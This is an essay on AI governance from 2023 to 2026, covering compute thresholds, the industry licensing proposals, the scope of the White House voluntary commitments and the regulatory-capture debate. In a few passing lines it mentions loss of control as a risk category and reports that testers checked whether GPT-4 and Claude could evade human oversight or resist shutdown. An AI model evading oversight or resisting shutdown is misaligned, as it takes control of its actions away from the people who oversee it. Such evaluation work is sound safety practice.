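A company that makes such a promise has to decide how often to test. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, explained that nobody can easily predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, so Anthropic tested "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". The measure it used for those intervals was effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. A model's effective compute is roughly the training compute that a developer would have needed to get the same capability with an older,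 fixed set of algorithms:

effective compute ≈ training compute × improvement in algorithmic efficiency

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a later version of the same document, describes a threefold increase in compute combined with a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency as a ninefold "effective scaleup". GPT-4's training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A run scaled up from it in this way would use 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26, but its effective compute, measured relative to GPT-4's algorithms, would be about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

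The difference also affects when tests happen. If a company tests after every fourfold increase and counts only operations, the new run won't trigger a test, because compute has only tripled. If the company counts effective compute, which rises ninefold, a test comes due about 44% of the way through the run.

Effective compute is harder to use in a law than in a company's own policy, because people disagree about how to adjust for algorithmic efficiency. Amodei told the Senate that efficiency was roughly doubling each year, but other published estimates are as high as a factor of 60. A law with a threshold of 10^26 in 2023 terms would, a year later, cover runs above 5 × 10^25 on Amodei's figure and above 1.7 × 10^24 on the highest one. A company that gets the adjustment wrong tests its models too early or too late, but a regulator that makes the same mistake misjudges which companies the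 law covers, and some of them will sue. A count of operations is cruder, but parties who disagree about it can check the same records.

Amodei called policies like Anthropic's a "prototype" for regulation and said they were no substitute for it. Anthropic has since changed its policy. In the 2026 version, it separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This is also an argument for regulation, since a law could bind all developers at once.

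### The 2026 framework

Anthropic (2026) set out what such a law might contain in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. Quartz quoted Amodei as saying it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI".

The framework applies to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops "AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP".
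- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic also wanted a way to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models, and offered several options, including one that would require an agency to go to court first.

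| | June 2023 comment | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | 10^26, offered tentatively | 10^25 |
| What crossing it triggers | Registration and, for the time being, a review | Testing, publication and independent evaluation |
| Condition on the company | None | AI revenue or research spending |
| Developers with only smaller models | Must test them once a risk threshold exists | Exempt |

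The figure fell by a factor of ten while the duties attached to it became much heavier, although Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. The condition on company size probably explains much of the drop. The high figure kept small developers off the register in 2023, but the revenue and spending tests protect them in 2026, so the compute figure can be lower. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that Anthropic had already supported a California bill with a company-size threshold, which Amodei said kept the bill from stifling start-ups.

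Anthropic's new threshold is a tenth of its 2023 figure, but it may correspond to about the same capability because algorithms have improved. If algorithmic efficiency doubled each year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, it rose eightfold in three years. A model that needed 10^26 operations to train in June 2023 would then need about 1.25 × 10^25 in June 2026, close to the new threshold. If efficiency tripled each year, the model would need only 3.7 × 10^24, and the new threshold would be the more lenient of the two. Anthropic doesn't mention its 2023 number in the framework, so the match may be a coincidence. It does write that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall further, in which case a capability threshold might make sense, and it wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

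Anthropic called the 10^26 figure provisional in 2023, so the lower number doesn't show that it secretly thought 10^26 was too high then, or that it picked the figure to keep its own models off the register. The role of compute has clearly changed. In 2023 Anthropic wanted tests for all models, with compute deciding only who had to register and, for a while, whose models got a review. In 2026 compute and company size together decide who has to test.

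This makes the newer proposal narrower for some models. For example, a start-up that copies a dangerous ability from a larger model into a small one would eventually have had to test the small model under the 2023 comment. The 2026 framework would not require that testing, although the larger model's developer would have a channel for reporting the copying if it noticed.

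## What Microsoft, Google, IBM and Meta asked for

Of the four, only Microsoft joined OpenAI in asking Congress to license the most capable models. Google wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in their own industries, IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and Meta defended the free release of its models. Microsoft, Google and IBM made proposals specific enough to compare.

| | Microsoft | Google | IBM |
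|---|---|---|---|
| What brings special rules | A highly capable model, or AI that controls critical infrastructure | An intended use that could cause serious harm | A high-risk use |
| Who enforces them | A new agency alongside existing ones | Existing agencies, with guidance from the standards agency NIST | Existing agencies |
| Small developer | No model license while compute sets the threshold | Risk assessment if its product is for a high-risk use | Impact assessment if its product is for a high-risk use |
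| GPT-4-class model already on sale | Unclear | Nothing new for the model itself | Nothing new for the model itself |

### Microsoft's license for models

In *Governing AI*, published nine days after the May 16 hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new agency to run it. The license would cover what he called highly capable models, a small group of very advanced models, some of them "redefining the frontier". He said the aim was not to regulate the "rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". To get a license, a developer might have to notify the government before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and outside experts test the model before release.

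Smith suggested beginning with a compute threshold, as "the best option on offer today", and turning it into a capability threshold "in short order". He called compute a "tractable proxy" for what a model can do, though an imperfect one that better algorithms would probably make less useful. He said a capability threshold would last longer but would be more complex.

Smith's temporary threshold was more practical than Altman's preference for a list of capabilities, because a law could take effect before anyone had written the list. But Smith didn't suggest a number. He also set no deadline for switching to capabilities, so the temporary threshold might easily have become permanent.

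It is unclear whether GPT-4 would have needed a license. Smith used it as an example of a highly capable model, and in a chart he placed it in the layer of technology that would require a license to deploy. But GPT-4 was also part of the ecosystem he wanted to leave alone. He reported that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude not capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down, so a capability threshold based on those tests would have excluded both.

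Smith proposed lighter requirements for products already on sale. He wanted companies to attest that they followed NIST's risk management framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, if they sold AI to the federal government for decisions about people's rights or access to services. He also supported a public registry of high-risk systems. Both measures would have applied to small vendors, regardless of model size.

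Microsoft repeated its request for licensing in its June comment to the NTIA. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* describes it as a request for licensing "foundation models and infrastructure providers". The summary probably just leaves out the words "highly capable", which makes the request sound much broader than Smith's plan.

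In his written testimony of September 12, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Smith supported a licensing plan from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. He wrote that most AI models do discrete tasks, such as translating text, and need no new law. This time he did not mention a compute threshold.

Jon Ossoff, who had pressed Altman for a definition in May, asked Smith whether the law should cover the most powerful models at any given moment or set a threshold of capability or power. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith called this "one of the critical questions" and did not choose between the two. He said models like GPT-4, which might do 10,000 things well, were relatively easy to regulate because there were so few of them. But an academic might build an open-source model that did only four things well and needed fewer chips, and he said it would need safety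 controls too if someone could use it to create a virus that spread around the planet.

The compute threshold Smith had suggested in May would probably miss the academic's model. He also told Ossoff that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one. Both concerns are difficult to meet, because controls strict enough to prevent a pandemic would heavily burden one academic. Four months after offering to help governments define the threshold, Microsoft still had no definition that addressed this conflict.

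Smith was clearer about which step would need permission. In September he said developers would mostly need "a license to deploy", and compared it to the government certifying a new Boeing plane before an airline can fly it. He said they might also have to tell a regulator when a training run begins and ends. This put less weight on permission to train than in May, when he had written about a license to "develop or deploy" a model. His September example was a future "GPT-12", which suggests he was thinking mainly of models that did not exist yet.

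Microsoft's own policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), now relies on capabilities. The company monitors its most capable models for early signs of high-risk abilities and assesses a model more deeply if it finds them.

### Microsoft's license for data centers

OpenAI mentioned the licensing of computing providers only briefly. Microsoft, which would have been one of those providers, worked out the idea in more detail. Smith proposed that:

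- An operator would need a license to run a data center that tests or deploys highly capable models. It would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety.
- Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed data centers.
- Operators would check who their customers were, at least for sensitive uses. They might also report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.
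- If AI controlled something like the electrical grid, the operator would need a way to intervene when the software's own safeguards failed. Smith called this a "safety brake".

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the license. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips for OpenAI's exclusive use, and it sold access to GPT-4 through its cloud service, Azure. A company that already ran secure data centers could probably meet the standards more cheaply than a newcomer. Smith wrote that developers would have several vendors to choose from and could also qualify to run their own facilities. The license would also have given Microsoft new duties, but on balance it would probably have helped the company compete with smaller cloud providers.

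The argument for licensing data centers is stronger for training than for deployment. Training a frontier model takes a large, specialized machine, which a regulator can find and inspect. Smith acknowledged that running a finished model does not require the same specialized infrastructure, and that moving one across borders is "currently trivial". Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the September hearing that even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. He thought the government could effectively regulate only the use and deployment of models, because people who couldn't create them in the United States would create them elsewhere.

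Nvidia sells the chips, so it had its own reasons to dislike limits on training. But Dally was right that models are easy to copy. Anyone who steals a model or downloads it legally can run it on a machine whose owner has no license.

### Google and the existing agencies

Google published its plan on May 19, 2023, six days before Microsoft. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2023), announced the white paper *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*. Google recommended in the white paper that high-risk AI systems come with documentation and undergo risk assessments by independent experts, who could be internal or external. Companies would disclose the results, with protection for trade secrets.

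Google defined high-risk systems as those intended for applications with a material risk of significantly harming people or property, or of "imperiling access to essential services". It did not use compute in the definition or propose a license.

Google asked for a "hub-and-spoke approach" in its NTIA comment, which is quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* NIST would be the hub, giving guidance to the agencies that already regulate finance, health care and other industries. Google thought this would work better than a new agency writing "upstream rules" that could not adapt to the many settings where people use AI.

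Microsoft agreed with much of this. Smith quoted Google's white paper approvingly on the role of existing regulators and told the Senate that he would not want to move drug approvals from the Food and Drug Administration to an AI agency. If a bank used GPT-4 to assess mortgage applications, both companies would have wanted regulators to enforce the existing laws against discrimination, but they disagreed about whether the model itself needed oversight before anyone built a product with it.

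This disagreement matters most for misuse. If someone asked a general chatbot for help making a pathogen, the chatbot would not be high-risk under Google's definition, because its developer never intended that use. It also isn't obvious which industry regulator would be responsible. Google did recommend government funding for AI safety research and export controls on AI software that posed security risks, but neither measure would require a developer to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in its own country.

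*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, supported Google's approach because licensing AI before release could delay or prevent its benefits. This is a serious objection to licensing AI products in general, but it has less force against Microsoft's plan, which would have required licenses for only a few models.

The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* raises another problem, that NIST lacks enforcement authority. Google would presumably answer that the industry regulators have that authority, but no industry regulator covers some products, such as a general chatbot. Consumer Reports suggested making the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers across much of the economy, responsible for AI accountability.

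For some small developers, Google's plan would have been stricter than Microsoft's. A start-up selling a medical tool would have had to do a risk assessment even if its model was tiny. The plan would have imposed no new requirements on GPT-4 or Google's chatbot, Bard, until somebody built a product for a high-risk use. This suited Google, which was then training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Under OpenAI's June proposal, Google might have needed a license to create a model like Gemini.

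Google was not entirely opposed to licensing, however. In June, Walker told the Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would oversee the licensing of large language models, according to a report on Newsio (2023). He wanted the government to look at the technology "more holistically", and thought NIST was well placed to lead. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published a month later, had co-authors from Google DeepMind.

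### IBM and the regulation of uses

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made a similar case at the May 16 hearing. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, she called AI "just a tool" and asked for "precision regulation", with rules for specific uses rather than the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses. Companies would then have to test their systems for bias, assess other ways they might affect the public, and attest that they had done both. Consumers would also know when they were dealing with an AI system. When Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, Montgomery said she didn't think so.

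Under IBM's plan, GPT-4 could have stayed on sale without a license or an assessment. A company offering it as a tool to rank job applicants would have needed an assessment, whether the company was IBM or a ten-person start-up. Montgomery also said that companies developing or using AI should appoint a lead ethics official and set up an ethics board or similar body, which would be much easier for IBM than for a small start-up. Her plan would have done more than the license OpenAI wanted to address harms such as biased hiring from existing models.

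IBM sells AI software and consulting to other businesses. Rules on how AI is used would have applied to many of its customers, but IBM was also preparing to sell them software for managing AI risks. It therefore had commercial reasons both to favor and to oppose such rules, and those reasons are little evidence of whether the plan would work.

The idea behind the plan is sensible, since the same model can do much more harm in some uses than in others. Smith said, for example, that an AI system making consequential decisions about vulnerable people should get more oversight than one that recommends music.

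Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who testified with Smith in September, argued against treating AI as neutral. He said facial recognition, for example, gives power to whoever is watching. He wanted lawmakers to draw on product liability law to regulate how companies design AI systems, and to ban some systems altogether.

A rule about uses also depends on the user's cooperation. A bank will probably file an impact assessment, but someone trying to make a weapon won't. The government can prosecute that person later, but prosecution does little to help if the weapon has already worked. IBM's plan is therefore a good way to deal with discrimination in lending or hiring, but catastrophic misuse requires additional measures.

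### Meta, Hugging Face and open models

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023. Most companies could download the model for free and use it commercially on their own computers. A license like the one Smith described in May would have made this kind of release difficult for any model it covered, because he wanted deployment in licensed data centers and monitoring after release. Meta could not monitor copies on other people's machines or recall them if somebody discovered a dangerous ability.

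Whether such a license would have covered Llama 2 depends on the threshold. Meta's largest version had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 2 was trained with about a twenty-fifth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. A threshold near GPT-4's level would not have covered Llama 2 or the small developers who built products on it. It would have been a concern for Meta only with later, larger models, if it wanted to keep releasing them openly.

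Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the principle as well. He told the Financial Times in October that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, and that debate about existential risk was premature because existing systems were so limited. His view implied that neither GPT-4 nor its immediate successors needed a license.

Meta made its money from advertising, so it could afford to give its models away, and free models put pressure on rivals that charged for theirs. Open release also benefits the public, since academics and small companies can study and adapt models they could never have paid to train. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the release can't be undone. LeCun's argument relies on the limits of current systems, so it is fairly convincing for a model like Llama 2 but less so as a reason to decide now that no future model should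 need permission.

Microsoft was also Meta's preferred partner for distributing Llama 2, so it had some reason to protect open models. In September, Smith listed the effect on open-source models among the "critical consequences" of licensing that Congress should consider. He told Ossoff that Microsoft was building safety controls into its data centers so that open models could run there without causing harm, but those controls would not cover models run elsewhere.

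Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, was more concerned in 2023 with European law. The European Parliament's June draft of the AI Act set requirements for foundation models of any size, including open ones. In July, Hugging Face, the software platform GitHub and several open-source groups published a joint paper asking for requirements proportionate to the model and separate treatment of open-source development. They also wanted the law to make clear that developers could share components in public repositories without taking on the Act's duties.

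The joint paper's approach mattered more to small developers of open models than Microsoft's plan did, because the Parliament's draft had no compute threshold to exempt them. It would have put heavier duties on closed models like GPT-4 than on comparable open ones. That would have helped Hugging Face, whose business depended on people publishing models, but lighter duties also make sense for volunteers who share their work and earn nothing from it.

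If a law exempts smaller models, how it measures size affects which models it covers. BLOOM, an open model from a 2022 project that Hugging Face coordinated, has 176 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as Llama 2. But it trained on only 366 billion tokens, so it used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of Llama 2's total. A parameter threshold could cover BLOOM and exempt Llama 2, although Llama 2 is generally more capable.

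## The White House commitments and their limit to models beyond the current best

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta disagreed about licensing, but on July 21, 2023, they all accepted the same voluntary pledges at the White House, as did Amazon, Anthropic and Inflection. Breaking a pledge carried no penalty. A scope clause limited most of the specific promises to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) "overall more powerful" than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and every weaker model.

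### The eight pledges

The pledges appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Red-teaming means having people attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Pledge | Does the scope clause limit it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, inside and outside the company | Yes for tests of new releases, no for a promise of safety research |
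| 2. Work toward sharing information about risks with companies and governments | No |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights from theft | Yes |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Yes for the marking, no for work on common standards |
| 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | Yes |
| 7. Prioritize research on risks to society | No |
| 8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

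The limit to models beyond the current best applies "where commitments mention particular models". Five of the eight commitments do, using phrases such as "models in scope" or "systems within scope". The other three apply regardless of which models a company has, but they commit companies to little that anyone could check. The seventh, for example, commits companies "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

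The limit is easy to overlook because the White House introduced the pledges by saying that companies must make sure "their products are safe before introducing them to the public", which sounds like it covers all products. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. That is about right for five of the pledges but too narrow for the other three.

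The exclusion made little difference to GPT-4's pre-release testing, since OpenAI had already tested the model and published the results. It made more difference to continuing duties, such as rewarding people who find flaws. The clause also would not have covered a new product built on GPT-4, because the underlying model was no more powerful than before.

### What the clause leaves open

The clause lists five example models that a new one would have to beat: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. It does not define whether the "current industry frontier" means the frontier in July 2023 or when a company releases its next model.

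Suppose one company releases a model that clearly beats GPT-4, and six months later a second company releases one that also beats GPT-4 but is weaker than the first company's. The clause covers both models if the comparison stays fixed at July 2023, but only the first if new models are compared with the best one at the time of their release. Under that second reading, a company that was always behind the leader would never have to red-team anything under the pledges.

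If the comparison moves with time, a model becomes one of the "currently released models" once its company releases it, and it can't be more powerful than itself. Taken literally, the fifth pledge, which is about marking the output of publicly available systems, would then cover nothing. A company could avoid this problem by making the comparison once, just before release. Fixing the comparison at July 2023 also avoids it, and seems to fit the list of named models better. The fixed date is also much stricter over time, because more and more new models are better than GPT-4.

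The clause provides no test or judge for deciding whether a model surpasses the current best "overall". A new model might beat GPT-4 at programming and lose to it on medical questions. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted that there seemed to be no benchmarks for judging whether companies had kept their word, and the White House could not give a timeline for outside checks. Presumably each company would decide for itself whether its model was covered, though a company that advertised its model as the best in the world would struggle to claim that it was out of scope.

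On either reading, the limited pledges do not cover a model exactly equal to GPT-4. Inflection's next large model, Inflection-2, used about half the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 and was probably less powerful overall, so Inflection may have been able to release it without any of the five limited pledges applying. Meta had released Llama 2, trained with far less compute than GPT-4, three days before the White House announcement, and could have improved it a great deal before those pledges applied. The pledges also did not restrict open release. The third covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Ee and O'Brien observed that the companies had given no details on how they would decide whether to publish weights.

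It is harder to tell whether the clause covers narrow models. A model that only designs proteins might be far better than GPT-4 at designing a toxin, but it couldn't write a letter, so it would be odd to call it more powerful overall. CNAS thought the clause seemed to exclude such systems. Yet biological, chemical and radiological risks come first in the list of dangers that red-teamers are supposed to look for. One could argue that a biology model should be compared only with other biology models, since the clause compares image generators separately. But the clause names no biology model for comparison, and no audio model either, although the fifth pledge covers audio.

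### The wording of September 2023

On September 12, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the commitments. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called them "an important bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was on the way.

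Under the July clause, these companies would have promised very little about any particular model until they overtook OpenAI. The new text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers a new model if it beats the signing company's own best so far. A new IBM model that beat IBM's previous best would be covered even if it was far weaker than GPT-4.

This was a considerable expansion, in the opposite direction from a rule aimed only at the largest laboratories. But it introduced a gap, because the July comparison was with models that companies had *released*, while the September comparison was with a model the company had *produced*. If a laboratory trains a very large model for internal use and sells a smaller version that still beats everything on the market, the July clause would cover the smaller version. The September clause, read literally, would not, because the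 company has already produced something better.

The September text is also softer about the listed dangers. Companies were to give them significant attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This limit is sensible for a company like Adobe, whose image tools are unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen, but it also lets companies decide what is relevant.

The White House did not specify in the new document whether its terms replaced the July clause for the first seven companies. If the July clause still applied to those seven, the smaller companies had made a broader promise. Cohere, a start-up, would have had to red-team a new model that was better than its previous one but weaker than GPT-4, while Meta could have released an identical model without red-teaming it.

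### Who proposed the pledges and who accepted them

The companies wrote at least some of the first drafts of the commitments. According to The New York Times' *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.’s Harms* (2023), Microsoft's Brad Smith said that after the White House meeting in May, officials asked the leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draw up rules for themselves. FedScoop's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith said AI ‘homework’ from White House helped speed pace* reports that Smith gave more detail at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said Microsoft sent in its draft on a Sunday, and on Monday morning Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, called to congratulate the company on being first. They also gave it a grade of "Incomplete" and wanted more promises.

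So Microsoft made a proposal, and the government asked for more. How much the government gained by asking is uncertain, because The New York Times reported that most of the companies were already having outsiders test their systems. There is less evidence about the other companies. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes the process as "coordinated by the White House". Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the four companies that Smith said received the assignment in May, so there is little evidence of their role beyond accepting the final text.

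Smith did not mention the scope clause in either account. The closest thing to direct evidence is a separate list of 14 commitments that Microsoft (2023) dated July 19, two days before the announcement. In it, Microsoft repeated its support for licensing a small number of very advanced models, but did not limit testing to those models. It promised to keep red-teaming its AI systems before release and to use independent testers for high-risk ones. It also promised outside testing of any "new and highly capable" foundation models it might train itself. A model could qualify for any of this testing without outperforming GPT-4.

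Microsoft was therefore willing to promise more about existing kinds of systems than the common text required. This is some evidence that Microsoft did not insist on the clause, though its July list may differ from the draft it sent in May. The clause looks more like OpenAI's June proposal to license models more capable than those already shown to be safe. All seven companies accepted the clause, but the public evidence does not establish who proposed it. It could have been OpenAI, another company, or an official who had read the same papers.

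### Three definitions of a frontier model

Microsoft's list also included a joint promise with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to set up a forum on AI testing standards. On July 26 the four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. In the launch announcement, Anthropic (2023) and the other founders defined frontier models as large, versatile models whose capabilities "exceed" those of the most advanced existing models.

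The British government chose a broader definition for its November summit at Bletchley Park. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also covers some narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, so the protein-designing model could have been on the agenda.

Earlier, in May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues had defined frontier models even more broadly, to include those close to the best existing ones. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, is about testing models for dangerous abilities.

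| Definition | GPT-4 in mid-2023 | A slightly weaker model | A model better than GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House clause, July 2023 | Out | Out | In |
| Frontier Model Forum | Out | Out | In |
| UK summit | In | Out on a strict reading | In |
| Shevlane and colleagues | In | In, if close enough | In |

The Forum and the British government applied their definitions more loosely than they had written them. The Forum required members to "develop and deploy" frontier models as it defined them. A deployed model already exists, so it can't exceed every existing model, and on a strict reading no organization qualified, including the founders. The British government interpreted the word "match" in its definition loosely. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* counts the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as frontier AI, although CNAS considered GPT-4 the best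 general-purpose system of the time.

The definitions also served different purposes. The British one set the agenda for a meeting, and a broad agenda has few drawbacks. The Forum's helped determine which companies could join. Only the White House clause determined which models a company had promised to test, so its narrowness had more practical effect.

For that purpose, "close to the best" seems the most sensible of the three approaches. If GPT-4's successor could help someone make a weapon, a rival's model that was 2% worse probably could too. But someone would have to decide how close is close enough, and a company near the line would have good reason to dispute the decision. All of these definitions require someone to compare models, whereas the fixed number in the October executive order required only counting operations.

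### How far the companies kept their pledges

The pledges were supposed to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and they survived the revocation of the executive order in January 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on whether companies kept them. It scores the 15 companies that joined in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

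The researchers turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the question asked by the end of 2024. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

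The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, IBM 53%, Inflection 37% and Apple 13%. The seven July signatories averaged 69% and the eight September signatories about 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the pledges better.

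Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes down to Palantir, which gets zero in their text and full marks in their chart:

- With Palantir at zero, the 16 scores average 16.7%.
- With Palantir at 100%, they average 22.9%.

Palantir's published overall score of 36.7% can be reproduced only with the zero, so 17% is probably the intended figure. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

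A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only the sixth pledge, on public reports, clearly required companies to publish the kind of evidence the researchers were looking for, and companies have good reasons not to reveal how they protect model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points but argue that companies could disclose more without harming security.

Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, partly because the July scope clause names several flagship models. The clause names them as the models a new one has to beat. If the comparison moves with each release, the five limited pledges would cover a flagship only if it led the whole industry when it came out, which can't have been true of every company's flagship. So some of the zeros may be for models that the July signatories never promised to test or protect. The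 September wording makes this defense much weaker for the companies that joined later, since a flagship is usually better than the company's previous best.

Companies can't use the clause to excuse poor results on the pledges it doesn't cover. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, which they earned by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, though Wang and colleagues complain that some pledges are so vague that it is hard to tell what would fulfill them.

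It is also hard to tell how much of the good behavior the pledges caused. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could have published a report six months after signing, saying what they had done for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. They praise a web page on which Anthropic matches its actions to its promises, but a list like that doesn't show whether the company would have taken those actions without the pledges.

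## The dispute over whether developers shaped the rules to suit themselves

Most of the White House pledges applied only to models beyond the best existing ones, and the threshold in the October executive order was about five times GPT-4's training compute. Some critics think the scope was this narrow because the companies steered the rules to their own advantage. Defenders think it was the right design for dangers that are rare but severe, and that it spared small firms. Others attribute it to officials' own worries about national security, in which case the companies may only have agreed to what the government already wanted.

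These explanations overlap, since a rule can suit a company and still be a good rule. Choosing between them also depends on what counts as regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's very broad definition of capture as the process through which special interests affect what the state does. That would include almost all successful lobbying, even by consumer groups. The accusation in 2023 was that the public would lose out, so critics have to show both that the companies influenced the scope and that a different scope would have been better for the public.

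### Would licensing shut out smaller rivals?

At the May hearing, Gary Marcus warned that heavy rules could "keep out the little players". Other critics accused the companies of wanting that outcome. Alex Ratner, chief executive of Snorkel AI, called Altman's argument "self-serving", according to AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023). He thought regulating so early would lock in the lead of the few companies that could afford to train large models. In October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said some large companies would "rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were creating fear of human extinction, as LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reported. In a post reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, Meta's Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting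 "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

Some investors agreed, including Marc Andreessen. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* used an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported sincerely and bootleggers supported because it was good for business. Andreessen thought some AI executives supported regulation for the same reason as the bootleggers. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, so it had its own interest in opposing licenses.

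Spelled out, the argument has four steps, and each has a reply.

| Step in the argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| Getting a license takes money, lawyers and time | These costs are small beside the cost of training a frontier model |
| Small firms and open-source projects would have to bear them too | Not if the license starts at a level of compute they can't afford |
| With fewer rivals, the licensed companies would gain power | Competition authorities could act against abuses, and weaker models would stay available |
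| The companies asked for licensing for this reason | A company can benefit from a rule that it wants for other reasons |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) responds to the concern about cost by arguing that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so complying would add little to what they already spend. He doesn't estimate the added cost. His argument is more convincing for paperwork and testing than for a license that the government can refuse, because a long delay could cost a young company far more than legal fees.

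Marcus (2023), in *Controlling AI*, thought Altman was at least partly sincere, having sat three feet from him throughout the testimony. But Marcus didn't think this sincerity mattered much, because Microsoft might want something different from Altman, and the outcome would depend on what governments did and whether they heard from independent scientists and civil society.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more detailed case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023. They thought governments could not enforce it, because malicious developers would ignore the requirement and monitoring data centers would catch them only while training stayed expensive. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to a given level of performance became 44 times cheaper. If language models followed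 the same trend, a 10^26-operation training run that cost $70 million would cost about $1.6 million seven years later. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a compute threshold would gain governments "a few years of time" at most.

They also thought licensing would concentrate the market, which would create its own risks. Thousands of apps running on one model would share its security flaws. If every employer screened applicants with the same model, one bad judgment could shut a person out of every job. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

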